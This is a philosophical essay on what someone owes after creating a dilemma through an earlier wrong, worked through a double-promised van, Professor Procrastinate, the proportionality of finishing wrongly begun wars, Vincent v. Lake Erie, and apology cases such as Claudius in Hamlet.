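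The harm that geoengineering does to innocent people is certainly a reason against it, but anyone who has concluded that it is the lesser evil has already weighed that harm. She would be counting it twice if she treated the marring that comes from causing it as a further reason against the act, even one that other reasons outweigh. If a government refused to act because its ministers didn't want geoengineering on their consciences, and millions starved, the ministers would have put their own moral record before other people's lives. It would be strange if the famine didn't count against that record.

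Two of Gardiner's other points do bear on what to do. People who have spent decades avoiding emissions cuts have a motive to believe that geoengineering is their only remaining option, so they should check whether it is. He mentions a massive programme to develop cheap clean energy, a reserve of solar panels for emergency use, and an international scheme to help refugees. If measures like these would be enough, they don't have to resort to geoengineering. Similarly, the man with two fiancées should be suspicious of his reasoning if he concludes that the woman he already prefers is the one who needs him more. He should think again, but if Clara does need him more, he should still marry her.

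Gardiner also doubts that we should plan for a disaster we can still prevent. He imagines a family who respond to the threat of climate chaos by building a fortified camp and taking the children out of school to train them in combat. They seem to be evading their responsibility to help stop the chaos. This is a reason against preparing for one's own failure while there is still time to avoid it, but it would not require the family to starve if the chaos came.

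The prospect that a dilemma will mar someone's life matters most before the dilemma exists. Gardiner thinks it is considerably worse to leave people with a choice that will mar their lives than with ordinary bad options, and that is a strong reason to cut emissions now. The man had a similar reason not to make his second promise. Once both women are expecting his child, it is too late to act on that reason, and he should not leave Clara at the altar just because he can't be proud of marrying her.

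## Whether an earlier wrong changes what is permitted now

If the man with two fiancées should marry Clara because she needs him more, then an innocent man who had to choose between the same two women should marry her too. The guilty man's fault in promising marriage twice therefore makes no difference to whom he should marry. Yet it is natural to think that his past changes something about his position besides how proud he can be of marrying her.

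An earlier wrong might change which option is right, so that the wrongdoer has to do something an innocent person would not have to do. It might change how much he must give up to limit the harm. Or it might have no effect on what he should do now and change only what he owes afterwards.

These claims have different implications for the van owner and for the man who lost one of his two vans to a thief. Suppose that Ann needs the van more than Ben does, and that hiring another would cost £90. If the earlier wrong changes which option is right, perhaps the van owner must lend the van to Ben, because he deceived Ben. If it changes how much he must give up, he should lend the van to Ann and pay the whole £90 to hire one for Ben, whereas the robbed man might fairly ask Ben to split the bill. If it changes only what he owes later, both men should do the same thing on Saturday, but the van owner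 must also apologise afterwards for the deception.

### Professor Procrastinate

A person's failings can bear on a choice before he has acted on them. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) imagine a Professor Procrastinate who is invited to review a book. He knows the subject better than anyone, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. If he declines, the editor will get an adequate review from someone else.

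The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) borrows a similar case from Zimmerman. You are invited to your ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to accept and be pleasant there, but if you go, you will freely decide to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone. In such cases, according to PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, doing the thing well is the person's best option, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is the worst, but she would in fact do it badly.

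Actualists judge an option by what the person would do if she took it, so they think Procrastinate should decline and you should stay away from the wedding. Possibilists judge an option by whether it is part of the best course the person could follow, so they think Procrastinate should accept and then write the review. Both answers are awkward. The editor will get no review if Procrastinate follows the possibilists' advice only as far as accepting, while the actualists' advice lets his laziness excuse him from a job he could perfectly well do.

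*Probabilism* offers a newer answer, designed to fit the view that people are free only if the future is open. If it is open, there may be no fact yet about whether Procrastinate would write the review, only a chance that he would. This probably better describes most people who doubt themselves. But if the chance is tiny, possibilists will still tell him to accept, and actualists will still see little point in his accepting.

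Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply to this apparent dilemma that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, he would have had no duty to say no. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also quotes their point that how we evaluate options is separate from which options we compare. Saying no can be better than saying yes, even though saying yes and then writing is better still.

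### Citing one's own misconduct

Actualism becomes dangerous when people apply it to themselves. Suppose a lodger sees £200 in his landlady's purse. He could leave it alone, but he is greedy, and if he doesn't take £20 he will take all of it. Taking £20 is better than taking everything, so actualists seem committed to saying that he ought to take £20. They can add that he also ought to take nothing, and that if he took nothing he would have done all he ought. But the landlady is unlikely to accept that his greed gave him a duty to take £20 from her.

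The lodger is treating his future theft as a given. A friend who can't talk him out of stealing, but might persuade him to steal less, may have to treat it that way too, and can sensibly tell him to leave most of the money. That advice states a contrary-to-duty obligation and doesn't imply that he may steal. The lodger cannot regard the theft as his friend does, because it is up to him whether he takes anything.

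It can be reasonable to plan around one's faults. The gambler does so when he takes the long way home to avoid the casino, and Procrastinate may be right to decline. But the gambler's plan makes his own walk longer, while the lodger's costs his landlady £20. The gambler also can't guarantee now how he will behave at the casino door, whereas the lodger can leave the purse alone. Expecting to fail can give us a reason to take precautions, particularly if we bear the burden ourselves, but it doesn't permit us to wrong someone because we would otherwise wrong her more.

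Expecting to do wrong later can also be a reason not to act now. In *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that civilians harmed in a just war are owed compensation even if the harm was proportionate, and considers states that suspect they will culpably fail to pay. That suspicion should make a state more reluctant to fight. It would be perverse for the state to leave compensation out of its plans on the ground that it would not pay.

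### Wars that should not have begun

Past wrongs are different because nobody can now avoid them. Some of the most careful work on how they affect present choices concerns war. Moellendorf (2008), in *Jus ex Bello*, argues that a state can be wrong to begin a war and right to continue it. He assumes that a just war needs a just cause, a reasonable prospect of success, harm in proportion to the good it does, and no untried peaceful alternative. Events can change whether a war meets each of these conditions. A government may have neglected diplomacy that would have worked, then find that the other side will no longer talk once fighting has started. Or an army that invaded without a just cause may become the only thing preventing a massacre. Fabre (2014), in *War Exit*, also separates the ethics of ending a war from the ethics of beginning it.

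In these cases the earlier wrong matters because it changed the circumstances. If the army is now preventing a massacre, that is a reason for it to stay, and the reason would be just as good if the army had arrived lawfully to help after an earthquake.

The philosopher David Rodin disagrees, as *Ending Wars* (Moellendorf, 2015) explains. Rodin imagines a man who wrongfully dangles someone from a window, then repents but is not strong enough to pull his victim in. The man must not let go, but Rodin thinks he still wrongs his victim by dangling him. A state that has begun an unjust war and cannot safely end it may likewise do wrong whatever it does. This is close to Donagan's view of the van owner.

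Moellendorf answers that the man was dangling his victim to terrify him and is now holding on to save him. Suppose a passer-by had rushed in and grabbed the victim, but could only hold on and shout for help. Nobody would accuse the passer-by of doing wrong. The repentant man is now doing the same thing for the same reason, so he does no wrong either. It seems right that he may hold on, though we might expect him to hold on for longer than the passer-by.

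### Counting the dead

Suppose a militia keeps shelling towns near a border. The government there could have stopped it by negotiating, but invaded instead, and the militia now refuses to talk. Ending the shelling is important enough to justify at most 1,000 civilian deaths. So far the invasion has killed 900 civilians, and the shelling is as bad as ever. The army can now end it, but doing so will kill 200 more civilians.

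The army may finish if we count only the 200 deaths still to come, which is well below 1,000, but it must stop if we count all the deaths, because the total would be 1,100. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, calls the first way of counting the Prospective View and the second the Quota View. He discusses just wars that turn out worse than expected, rather than wars wrongly begun, but his main argument applies to both.

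McMahan imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In this example, she may kill at most two people to save the five. She pulls the switch, but it malfunctions and kills two people standing nearby, while the trolley rolls on. She quickly repairs the switch. If she pulls it again, she will have killed three people in all, but she faces the same choice as before, between one death and five. He thinks she may pull it again, even if she had negligently overlooked the fault.

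It also doesn't seem to matter who pulls the switch. If a second bystander may pull it, it would be strange to forbid the first to do the same. Similarly, if the army went home and an ally could end the shelling with the loss of 200 lives, the ally would not have to count the 900 people the army had killed. McMahan credits much of this argument to Victor Tadros, who, prompted by Fabre's article, developed his own version in *Past Killings and Proportionality in War* (2018).

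Moellendorf finds the argument unconvincing. In his version, the limit is three deaths and the malfunction kills three people. If we count those deaths, the bystander must choose between killing three while the five die and killing four to save the five, and we have already assumed that four is too many. But we assumed that four is too many compared with killing nobody, which she can no longer choose. In the same way, 1,100 deaths are too many compared with never invading, but the government no longer has that option.

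Moellendorf himself gives a formula for when it is rational to finish an ordinary project that has gone over budget. Let B be the benefit of finishing, C₁ the costs so far and C₂ the costs to come, with costs as negative numbers. It is rational to finish if

B + C₁ + C₂ > C₁.

If we measure the benefit of ending the shelling by the number of deaths it could justify, finishing the war comes to 1,000 − 900 − 200 = −100, counting the 900 deaths so far and the 200 still to come. Stopping now comes to −900. The government should never have begun a war that would end at −100, but stopping now would be worse. The 900 deaths count equally against both options, so they don't affect the choice. According to Moellendorf, Rodin thinks moral reasoning can sometimes work this way too, so that a state may continue a war that is wrong as a whole.

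The best reason for counting every death is that otherwise there is no limit to the total. Suppose the army kills another 200 people, the shelling continues, and there is again good evidence that 200 more deaths would end it. On the Prospective View, the army may go on after 1,100 deaths, after 1,300 and after 13,000, although the aim was never worth more than 1,000. Moellendorf doubts that a method with this result measures proportionality at all. He adds that it would make it senseless to criticize the long war in Afghanistan, as many do, because its cumulative costs were too high.

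McMahan replies that if a government were wrong this often, we should stop trusting its forecasts. This is one way an earlier wrong can affect which option is right. A government that invaded when it could have negotiated has already shown poor judgement or bad faith. If finishing the war would actually cause 1,200 deaths instead of 200, both methods require the government to stop.

McMahan accepts, however, that past failures would not matter if the forecast really were reliable. Suppose a government should spend no more than $1 million to save one life, and has already spent $100 million on attempts that cost a penny each and failed through sheer bad luck. If another penny has a 99.99 per cent chance of saving the person, the government should obviously spend it.

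*Moral Sunk Costs*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, defends a position in between. Part of our reason to rescue people is the value of their well-being, which stays the same however many others have died in the attempt. But people also have a claim on our help as our moral equals, and Lazar argues that this claim weakens as others die for their sake. The people in the border towns can therefore ask for less after 900 deaths than at the start. Lazar doesn't say how fast the claim weakens, but he doubts that it weakens quickly. The case for ending the shelling would have to lose more than four-fifths of its strength before 200 more deaths became too many, so his view probably permits the army to finish.

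Lazar also suggests that deaths caused by incompetent or malevolent people should count less against the claims of those they were supposed to help. This seems fair to the people in the border towns, who did not choose invasion over talks. Oddly, though, it means that the government's fault makes the 900 deaths count for less in deciding whether to go on. The government must still answer for those deaths, but it shouldn't do so by leaving the towns under fire.

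The past can count directly against finishing if the same people would suffer twice. Suppose the 200 live in villages that the army has already bombed, and the government has paid nothing for the damage. The government would then be harming people it already owed compensation, which seems harder to justify than harming strangers.

The government also shouldn't treat its soldiers' deaths as a reason to continue the war. Politicians often say that if a war stops short of victory, the soldiers already killed will have died in vain. McMahan thinks that victory in a just war can partly redeem those deaths, but that redeeming them does little or nothing to justify the deaths of innocent people.

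### Who should bear the cost

Perhaps the passer-by at the window would be permitted to let go if holding on meant losing his arm, but the man who dangled the victim should hold on anyway. It seems that people who have wrongly put someone in danger must sacrifice more to rescue him than a bystander must.

Lazar suggests that if you are partly responsible for people being in the path of a trolley, your reasons to save them may be stronger. Lazar also suggests that if the five people in its path are to blame for somebody else being on the other track, they lose their claim to be saved when saving them would kill him, though diverting the trolley might still be permissible if it would only hurt his foot.

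Having to bear more of the cost can change which option is right. If the man whose van was stolen has no duty to spend £90 on a replacement, he has to choose between Ann and Ben. The van owner does have that duty. If he spends the money, Ann gets his van, Ben gets a hired one, and he lets neither of them down.

This extra cost may partly be compensation paid early, since he might otherwise owe Ben the money next week. But that doesn't explain the window case, where no later payment would make up for letting the victim fall. The duty also affects how we judge what the van owner does on Saturday. If he could hire a van for Ben but prefers to keep his £90, he does wrong on Saturday as well as on Wednesday. He can't excuse himself by predicting that he will be too mean to pay.

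The duty has limits. McMahan holds that how much harm a person can be liable to, in defence of someone he threatens, depends on how serious the wrong is and how responsible he is for it. By the same reasoning, the van owner need not sell his house to save Ben's Saturday. The duty also requires him to discount only his own interests, so he may not take the £90 from his daughter's savings.

That restriction causes a problem when the wrongdoer is a state. Suppose the army could reduce the civilian deaths from 200 to 50 by clearing the militia's positions on foot instead of bombing them, but would lose 100 soldiers. A state that was wrong to invade seems to have more reason to accept those losses than a state that was right to invade. But the ministers who ordered the invasion will not do the fighting, and the soldiers may be conscripts who had no say in it. The government should look first for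 burdens it can fairly impose, such as giving up a disputed valley or paying to move civilians out of danger. The ministers should give no weight to how a compromise would make them look.

In a guest post for Daily Nous, *Israel, Hamas, and “Blowback”*, Bazargan-Forward asks how a state may defend itself if, as he supposes for the sake of argument, its own unjust policies foreseeably led to the attack on it. He stresses that such policies would not make the attack legitimate. But he thinks that whether the state's response is proportionate depends partly on whether it should have acted differently earlier and so avoided the need to cause harm now.

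This is hard to reconcile with McMahan's view that the bystander's negligence is irrelevant, though considering whose interests are at stake could partly resolve the conflict. A state's past injustice is a good reason to give less weight to its prestige or territorial ambitions, but a much weaker reason to give less weight to the lives of its citizens, most of whom did not make its policies.

### Whether leniency rewards the wrongdoer

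If a state may finish a war that it should not have begun, a government that wants such a war could invade, wait until withdrawal would be disastrous, and then say that it has no choice but to continue. Moellendorf considers a milder version of this worry, that his view makes it seem less important to decide beforehand whether a war is just, since later events might redeem it. He replies that part of the case for continuing is that stopping would compound the original injustice, and this does not justify that injustice.

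Counting only future deaths doesn't permit the strategy either, because before the invasion all 1,100 deaths lie in the future. A government that expects them may not invade on either method of counting, and it can't divide the war into stages of 900 and 200 deaths and approve each separately. McMahan defends making contingency plans, and compares this to a switch operator learning to repair the switch in case it fails. But the operator expects the switch to work, whereas the scheming government expects to get trapped.

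Such a government might invade regardless, confident that it will have permission to finish. A rule that it must always withdraw might deter it. But if it invaded anyway, the people in the border towns would suffer for the government's wrong by remaining under fire. A rule that tried to discourage arson by forbidding arsonists to help people out of burning buildings would have the same fault.

We can try to deter wrongdoers with later consequences, without forbidding the best act they have left. Ministers can lose office, and the state can pay reparations to the families of the 900. The van owner's friends may stop relying on his word. Moellendorf allows that even if a state is permitted to continue fighting, its failure to try diplomacy first may affect how it should fight and what it is liable for after the war.

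Later liability deters only people who expect to face it, and victorious governments often have little reason to expect it. That is a good argument for making liability more certain, perhaps by requiring the government to set aside money for the victims before the army goes any further, but not for letting the shelling continue.

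## What is owed for creating the dilemma and what for the choice made in it

The prospect of owing something afterwards may deter some wrongdoers, but people can also owe something when they have done nothing anyone would want to deter. Knowing what the van owner would owe if he had got into his dilemma blamelessly helps us work out what he owes for creating it.

### Debts without fault

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discusses someone who breaks a promise to help a person in distress. He thinks she should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and must make it up to the person she let down. He also recognises a duty of reparation, which he bases on "a previous wrongful act". Described this way, the duty does not cover her, because she did nothing wrong. Later in the same chapter, Ross bases reparation more broadly on injuring other people, which might cover her if letting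 someone down counts as an injury.

The van owner may have both kinds of debt. He did wrong on Wednesday, and reparation for that wrong is the kind Ross described first. If he then made the best choice available to him on Saturday, he is in the same position as the promise-breaker towards whichever friend went without.

Property cases are clearer than promise cases because the debt is easier to calculate. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window to get in, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks she was allowed to do this rather than freeze, but that she should pay for the food, the window and the furniture.

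The facts of the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) are similar. On 27 November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By ten at night, when the crew had finished unloading, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. Leaving without one would have been reckless, so they kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each line as it wore through, sometimes with a stronger one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock.

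The dock's owners sued for $1,200, alleging negligence. A jury awarded them $500, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the award, although it found that nobody had been negligent. The storm was worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and the crew had shown good judgement in staying. The shipping company had to pay because its crew had deliberately held the ship in place and so saved her at the dock owners' expense. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, the company would have owed nothing.

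The court compared the company to a starving man who takes the food he needs. Theologians held that he does no wrong, but he should still pay for the food when he can. The court also imagined that the crew had moored the ship with a valuable cable they found lying on the dock. The cable's owner could have recovered its value, however good the crew's reasons for using it. In an earlier Vermont case, a dock owner's employee had untied a boat that was sheltering from a storm, and the dock owner had to pay for the damage to it. So a dock owner may have to let a ship stay, and the ship's owner may have to pay for the damage it does by staying.

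Judge Lewis dissented, joined by Judge Jaggard. He thought that if the crew were not at fault, the damage was an accident, and that people who build docks and do business with ships accept that risk. He also found it odd to hold the company liable because the crew had renewed the lines. If they had used the strongest cables from the start, he argued, even the majority would have had to find the company not liable. This is a good point about the lines, but the majority's main distinction doesn't depend on them. Whatever ropes they used, the crew could have let the ship go, and they kept her tied to the dock because she was worth more than it was.

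### Why a blameless person might have to pay

Feinberg explains the hiker's debt with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. The hiker infringes the cabin owner's property rights without violating them, and she owes him compensation for infringing them. Feinberg argues that if she had infringed no right of his, he might deserve sympathy or charity, but she could hardly owe him compensation.

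The distinction also helps to explain which justified killings leave a debt. In *Self-Defense and Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1977) imagines an aggressor driving a tank at a victim who has nowhere to hide. Feinberg discusses another of her examples, in which the aggressor has tied a child to the front of the tank. The victim saves himself by blowing up the tank with an anti-tank gun, killing the aggressor and the child. Feinberg thinks the victim owes nothing for the aggressor's death but has a strong obligation to make amends in some way to the child's parents. The victim justifiably infringed the child's right to life, but the aggressor's right to life may not have protected him in this situation.

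One could reply that property rights contain an exception for emergencies, so the hiker infringes nothing. Feinberg answers that most of us don't understand these rights that way, since we would expect her to thank the owner, regret the damage and pay for it. That seems correct, but if our main reason for thinking that she infringed a right is that she owes compensation, saying that she owes it because she infringed a right explains little.

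The legal philosopher John Gardner offered a fuller explanation, which he called the continuity thesis. He was writing about tort law, the law under which people sue for wrongs such as negligence. As *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* summarises the thesis, the reasons behind a duty persist after someone breaches it, and they then give that person a further duty of redress. Since she can no longer do what she should have done, she should do the next best thing. Psarras considers the thesis as an account of why negligent people must compensate those they harm.

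*The Traces Left Behind* uses an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick to show how this might work. You have promised to go to dinner, and on the way you stop to help an accident victim. You should ring your hostess as soon as you can without neglecting the victim, and she could fairly complain if you never explained or suggested another evening. Gardner's thesis concerns breached duties, but it extends quite naturally to duties that someone rightly set aside. The fact that your hostess was expecting you was a good reason to arrive at seven, and it is still a good reason to phone at nine, once the victim is in an ambulance.

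According to *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, the most common criticism of the thesis is that it neglects the role of the wrongdoing. Someone who forgot the dinner has much the same reason to make it up to the hostess as someone who missed it because he stopped at an accident, but the one who forgot should say something very different when he calls her.

The thesis may also imply too much. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the dock's owners would have needed the repairs just as badly, yet the company would have owed them nothing. A defender could reply that the company would have breached no duty in that case, but would then need to explain why it breached one by holding the ship to the dock, when the court thought the crew had acted well.

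The Minnesota court's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it is only fair for whoever gets the benefit to pay the cost. The company saved a valuable ship by using somebody else's dock, and the hiker saved her life with somebody else's furniture. This explanation fits Ross's promise-breaker badly, because she gained nothing by missing her appointment. The accident victim gained, but few people would expect him to compensate his rescuer's hostess for a spoilt dinner.

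The debt also doesn't seem to depend on how much the debtor gained in the end. If the Reynolds had sunk after wrecking the dock, the company would have saved nothing, but it would still be strange for the dock's owners to have to pay for the repairs.

### Whether it is a debt or only decency

All three explanations assume that there is a debt to explain. In Blackburn's example, a coach rightly leaves Belinda out of the team and then takes trouble over her, which suggests that making up for a disappointment may be no more than decency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell similarly says that people in Ross's example should make it up to the promisee because doing so promotes important moral values. If compensation is never more than this, it would be kind of the owner to give Ann something for her lost Saturday, but he would not owe it to her.

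One difference is that the coach can choose how much time to spend on Belinda, and can reasonably spend it on another player who needs the help more. The hiker cannot send the money to a mountain rescue charity instead, even if she thinks the cabin owner is rich enough already. She also owes a definite amount, roughly what it will cost to replace what she used. Feinberg compares her debt to the duty to return something borrowed, which people don't usually regard as a kindness.

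Blackburn's objection is still a useful warning that not every disappointment leaves a debt. *The Traces Left Behind* discusses a case from the philosophers Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert in which someone could save five transplant patients only by killing an innocent person. She rightly lets the five die, and it would be odd to say that she owes their families compensation.

To explain such cases, *The Traces Left Behind* proposes that someone who acted rightly owes compensation or ought to feel compunction only if three conditions hold. The duty she set aside must be more than a general duty to do good. She must have owed it to people she could have foreseen affecting. What was bad about her act must not be negligible compared with what was good about it. The paper illustrates the last condition with a comic-book hero who misses a party because he is saving the world, and whose host doesn't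 notice his absence.

The last condition is more plausible when applied to compunction than to money. The hiker's life matters far more than a window and some chairs, but she should still pay for them. A debt doesn't shrink because incurring it did a great deal of good. The condition might excuse the hero from feeling bad, but if he had smashed a shop window on his way to save the world, someone would still have to pay the shopkeeper.

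### The van, with figures

Suppose Ann wants the van on Saturday to take furniture to an auction, and will lose £300 if she can't get there. Ben has to clear his flat by noon or lose a £1,000 deposit. On Friday evening they both hear there will be only one van. Ben pays a hire firm a non-refundable £50 to reserve a van for him if another customer returns one early. By Saturday morning nobody has, and there is no other van to hire. The owner lends his van to Ben, so Ann loses £300 and Ben saves his deposit. We can assume this is the right choice, because Ben has much more at stake.

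The clash could have come about in three ways. The owner may have had two vans until one was stolen on Friday, which he could not have foreseen. He may have had one van and carelessly forgotten about Ann when he promised it to Ben. Or he may have remembered Ann and promised it to Ben anyway, as in the original case.

| How the clash arose | Ann's £300 | Ben's £50 | Apology for the double promise |
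|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | He may owe it, though Ben might share it | He does not owe it | None |
| Carelessness | He owes it | He owes it | For not checking |
| Known from the start | He owes it | He owes it | For misleading Ben and risking Ann's Saturday |

Ann's claim is least certain after the theft. The conditions that Donagan read into promises made in good faith would excuse the owner. But he still had a van on Saturday, and he sent it to Ben. He was in much the same position as the crew of the Reynolds, who did not cause the storm but chose what to save from it. If he had promised Ann the blue van and Ben the white one, and the thief had taken the blue one, Ann would have a much weaker claim, because the theft rather than the owner's choice would have caused her £300 loss.

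Even if Ann has a claim after the theft, it is not obvious that the owner should pay all of it. Ben saved £1,000 because Ann went without, so if whoever benefits should pay, he ought to contribute, and he might well offer her half. Ann might also ask for nothing from a friend who was lending his vans for free and has just had one stolen. That would be generous, but she can only let him off if she has a claim.

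If the owner promised his only van twice, he can hardly ask Ben to contribute. Ben could answer that there would be nothing to share if the owner had told him on Wednesday that the van was taken. The owner's fault makes Ann's claim to her £300 more secure and settles who should pay, but it does not increase the amount.

Ben's £50 is a different matter because he got the van. The owner kept his promise on Saturday, so he did not infringe any right it gave Ben. In the theft case, Ben has no claim, since he spent the money as a sensible precaution against bad luck that the owner shared. But in the double-promise case, Ben spent it because the owner had given his word about a van he was not free to lend. Ben was entitled to better treatment on Wednesday, so the owner owes him the £50, even though he treated Ben as well as he could on Saturday.

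The owner might object that Ben has come out ahead. If he had turned Ben down on Wednesday, Ben would have hired a van in good time for £90. Instead Ben spent £50 and borrowed a van for nothing, so he is £40 better off. But suppose an employer pays a worker's wages late and this costs her £50 in bank charges. He can't refuse to cover the charges because she would be poorer still without the job, since he owed her the wages anyway. Ben didn't earn the loan of the van as she earned her wages, but the owner had promised it to him. Lending him the van kept that promise, so the owner can't also count the loan as payment for the £50. Anyone who still sides with the owner about the money should at least agree that he owes Ben an apology, because Ben was misled whether or not he made a profit.

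Ben would still have a claim even if the owner never had to choose. Suppose the auction house phones Ann late on Friday night to say that it has cancelled the sale. She no longer needs the van, so the owner can lend it to Ben without letting anyone down. But Ben has already spent his £50. Dunn's problem about luck arose because one of two equally careless men never has to break a promise, but that man may still owe something for having made it.

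Feinberg's hiker could have a debt of this kind if her predicament were her own fault, for example if she had read a storm warning and set out anyway. She could still break into the cabin to save her life, and she would owe its owner the same amount for the window and the furniture. But she would also owe something to the volunteers who spent the night looking for her. She would owe them for setting out, since breaking in did them no harm.

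After paying, the owner still owes apologies. If he was careless, he should tell both friends that he should have checked. If he knew about the clash all along, he should admit to Ben that he misled him and to Ann that he took a risk with her Saturday. In the theft case he has no fault to admit, but he should still tell Ann he is sorry and explain why Ben got the van.

Donagan would want the double-promiser to apologise to Ann both for Wednesday and for breaking his promise on Saturday. Hill could say that if he apologises for Wednesday, he need only explain Saturday's choice. They can agree about the money, because Ann is £300 out of pocket on either view. Her claim to it is therefore not evidence for either view of Saturday, and neither are the owner's feelings of guilt.

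### Charging each loss once

Compensation should count each loss only once, even if the owner is answerable both for creating the dilemma and for his choice in it. Ann lost £300 because he made the double promise and then sent the van to Ben. Counting her loss once for the promise and again for the choice, then adding Ben's £50, would give £650 instead of £350. If the owner paid Ann £600, she would be £300 better off than if he had kept his word, and the extra would be a fine rather than compensation. Perhaps he deserves a fine, but that needs a separate argument.

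The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to list the losses before asking who or what caused them. Ann lost £300 and Ben lost £50, so the owner owes £350, however many wrongs we think he committed. Several wrongs can each be a reason to pay the same sum. If the court in Minnesota had found the crew negligent, the company would have had another reason to pay for the dock, but the damage would still have been only $500.

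One payment can compensate for a loss that had two causes, but an apology covers two wrongs only if it mentions both. If Donagan is right, the owner could pay Ann in full, apologise for breaking his promise on Saturday, and still owe her an apology for what he did on Wednesday.

The debts are easier to tell apart when different people incur them. Suppose the owner falls ill and his sister, who knew nothing about the promises, has to decide on Saturday who gets the van. If she lends it to Ben, her brother still owes Ann £300 and Ben £50, while she owes Ann at most an explanation.

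But suppose she knows what each of them stands to lose and lends it to Ann because she likes her better. Ben then loses his £1,000 deposit. Her brother's double promise meant that somebody would lose at least £300, and her favouritism caused the other £700 of the loss. It seems fair for her brother to pay Ben £300, which he would have owed Ann if his sister had chosen well, and for her to pay the remaining £700. One could argue that he should pay more because he left the choice to her, but together they should pay Ben only £1,000 for the deposit. If her brother had made the same bad choice himself, he would owe Ben the whole £1,000, and the £50 as well, but not another £700 for choosing badly.

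The same method works when someone reduces the loss. On Gardner's view, the owner should look for the next best thing to lending Ann the van, such as driving her furniture to another auction the following week. If it sells there for £80 less than it would have on Saturday, he owes her £80 instead of £300. If instead Ben is so relieved about his deposit that he gives Ann £100, her loss falls to £200. The owner shouldn't profit from Ben's generosity, so he should pay Ann the £200 and offer Ben the other £100, along with the £50 he already owes him, which still comes to £350.

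## Apology and repair from someone who carries on

The van owner's trouble is over by Saturday night, so when he apologises to Ann, he has already stopped doing what he is apologising for. Other wrongdoers have to apologise while they are still committing the wrong.

Claudius has murdered his brother, taken his throne and married his widow. In act 3, scene 3 of the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Hamlet*, he tries to pray for forgiveness but can't, because he still has the crown, the ambition and the queen he killed for. "May one be pardoned and retain th' offense?" he asks. He reflects that criminals on earth often use their winnings to buy off the law, but that this won't work in heaven. He kneels anyway. Hamlet comes in and draws his sword, but he thinks Claudius is repenting and decides to kill him some other time, when he is less likely to go to heaven. Once Hamlet has gone, Claudius gets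 up and admits that he didn't mean his prayer.

Aquinas would have found this case easy. Like the sinful priest, Claudius is trapped only as long as he insists on keeping what he ought to give up, and he could abdicate. But earlier in the scene, the courtier Rosencrantz tells him that many lives depend on a king's, and that when a king falls he brings everyone else down with him. Rosencrantz is flattering him, and Claudius doesn't use the argument in his prayer. Suppose it were true, though, and his abdication would start a civil war. He would then have a good reason to keep the crown for now, but not the ambition. Could he apologise to Hamlet and mean it?

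### What an apology has to contain

The American philosopher Nick Smith has given the strictest account of what a full apology requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, he sets twelve conditions for what he calls a categorical apology. Among other things, the offender must establish the facts, accept blame, identify each harm separately, say which moral principles she broke, and then reform and provide redress. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Justice Through Apologies*, a review of one of his later books, he reduces these to four demands: give a detailed account of what happened, accept blame, compensate, and don't do it again. Claudius could meet the first two in a couple of sentences, but the other two would require much more of him.

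Smith (2013) doesn't think that anything less than a full apology is worthless. In *Just Apologies*, he prefers to look at the different ways something succeeds or fails as an apology, rather than ask whether it "is or is not" one.

Two other American philosophers, Linda Radzik and Margaret Urban Walker, have written mainly about making amends. In *Moral Repair*, Vives-Gabriel, Van Lent and Wettstein (2022) draw on both to work out what companies owe the people they have wronged. Radzik starts from the idea that someone who has wronged another must do something about it. For Walker, amends are actions people take to redress a wrong they acknowledge. Generosity that doesn't address what the victims suffered is only charity. Walker also holds that failing to confirm that a victim was wronged is a further wrong.

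### Treating the victim differently

Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, argues that an apology doesn't work by expressing remorse. In his example, Jack has given away Jill's secret. When she questions him, he admits that he told, and says that it was wrong, that he regrets it, and that he won't do it again. Jill now knows everything an apology could tell her, but Jack still hasn't apologised. An apology also doesn't require a strong feeling at the time. Jack could wait outside Jill's office and apologise without feeling a pang of regret just as she comes through the door.

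On Helmreich's view, an apology counteracts a way of treating someone. If Albie takes Annie's book without asking, returns it a week later and then behaves as before, he is acting as though it was fine to take it. Paying her for the book isn't enough, because he would also pay if he thought he could take people's books "for a price". He has to offer the money as less than he owes her and ask her to accept it anyway. Apologising also gives her the right to hold him to this. If he later brags about taking the book, she can point out that he apologised.

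When Helmreich objects to a wrongdoer behaving exactly as before, he is objecting to how she treats the victim. She can often change that before she can stop what she is doing, so his objection is often less of a problem for someone who carries on than it seems.

Helmreich also denies that apologies work by promising reform. A son can sincerely apologise to his dying father for an old insult, even though he will have no chance to behave better. He need only be disposed to treat his father accordingly if his father recovered. By the same reasoning, someone who can't yet stop might apologise sincerely if she would stop as soon as it was safe, though it is much harder to tell whether she would.

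### A dam that nobody can safely empty

Suppose a water company built a dam above a town after hiding a survey that found the rock unsound. Ten years later, a new engineer finds the survey. Half a million people now get their drinking water from the reservoir, and emptying it quickly could bring down the hillside. The safest plan is to lower the water over four years while building a pipeline from another source. Although the company should never have built the dam, it should keep running it for now.

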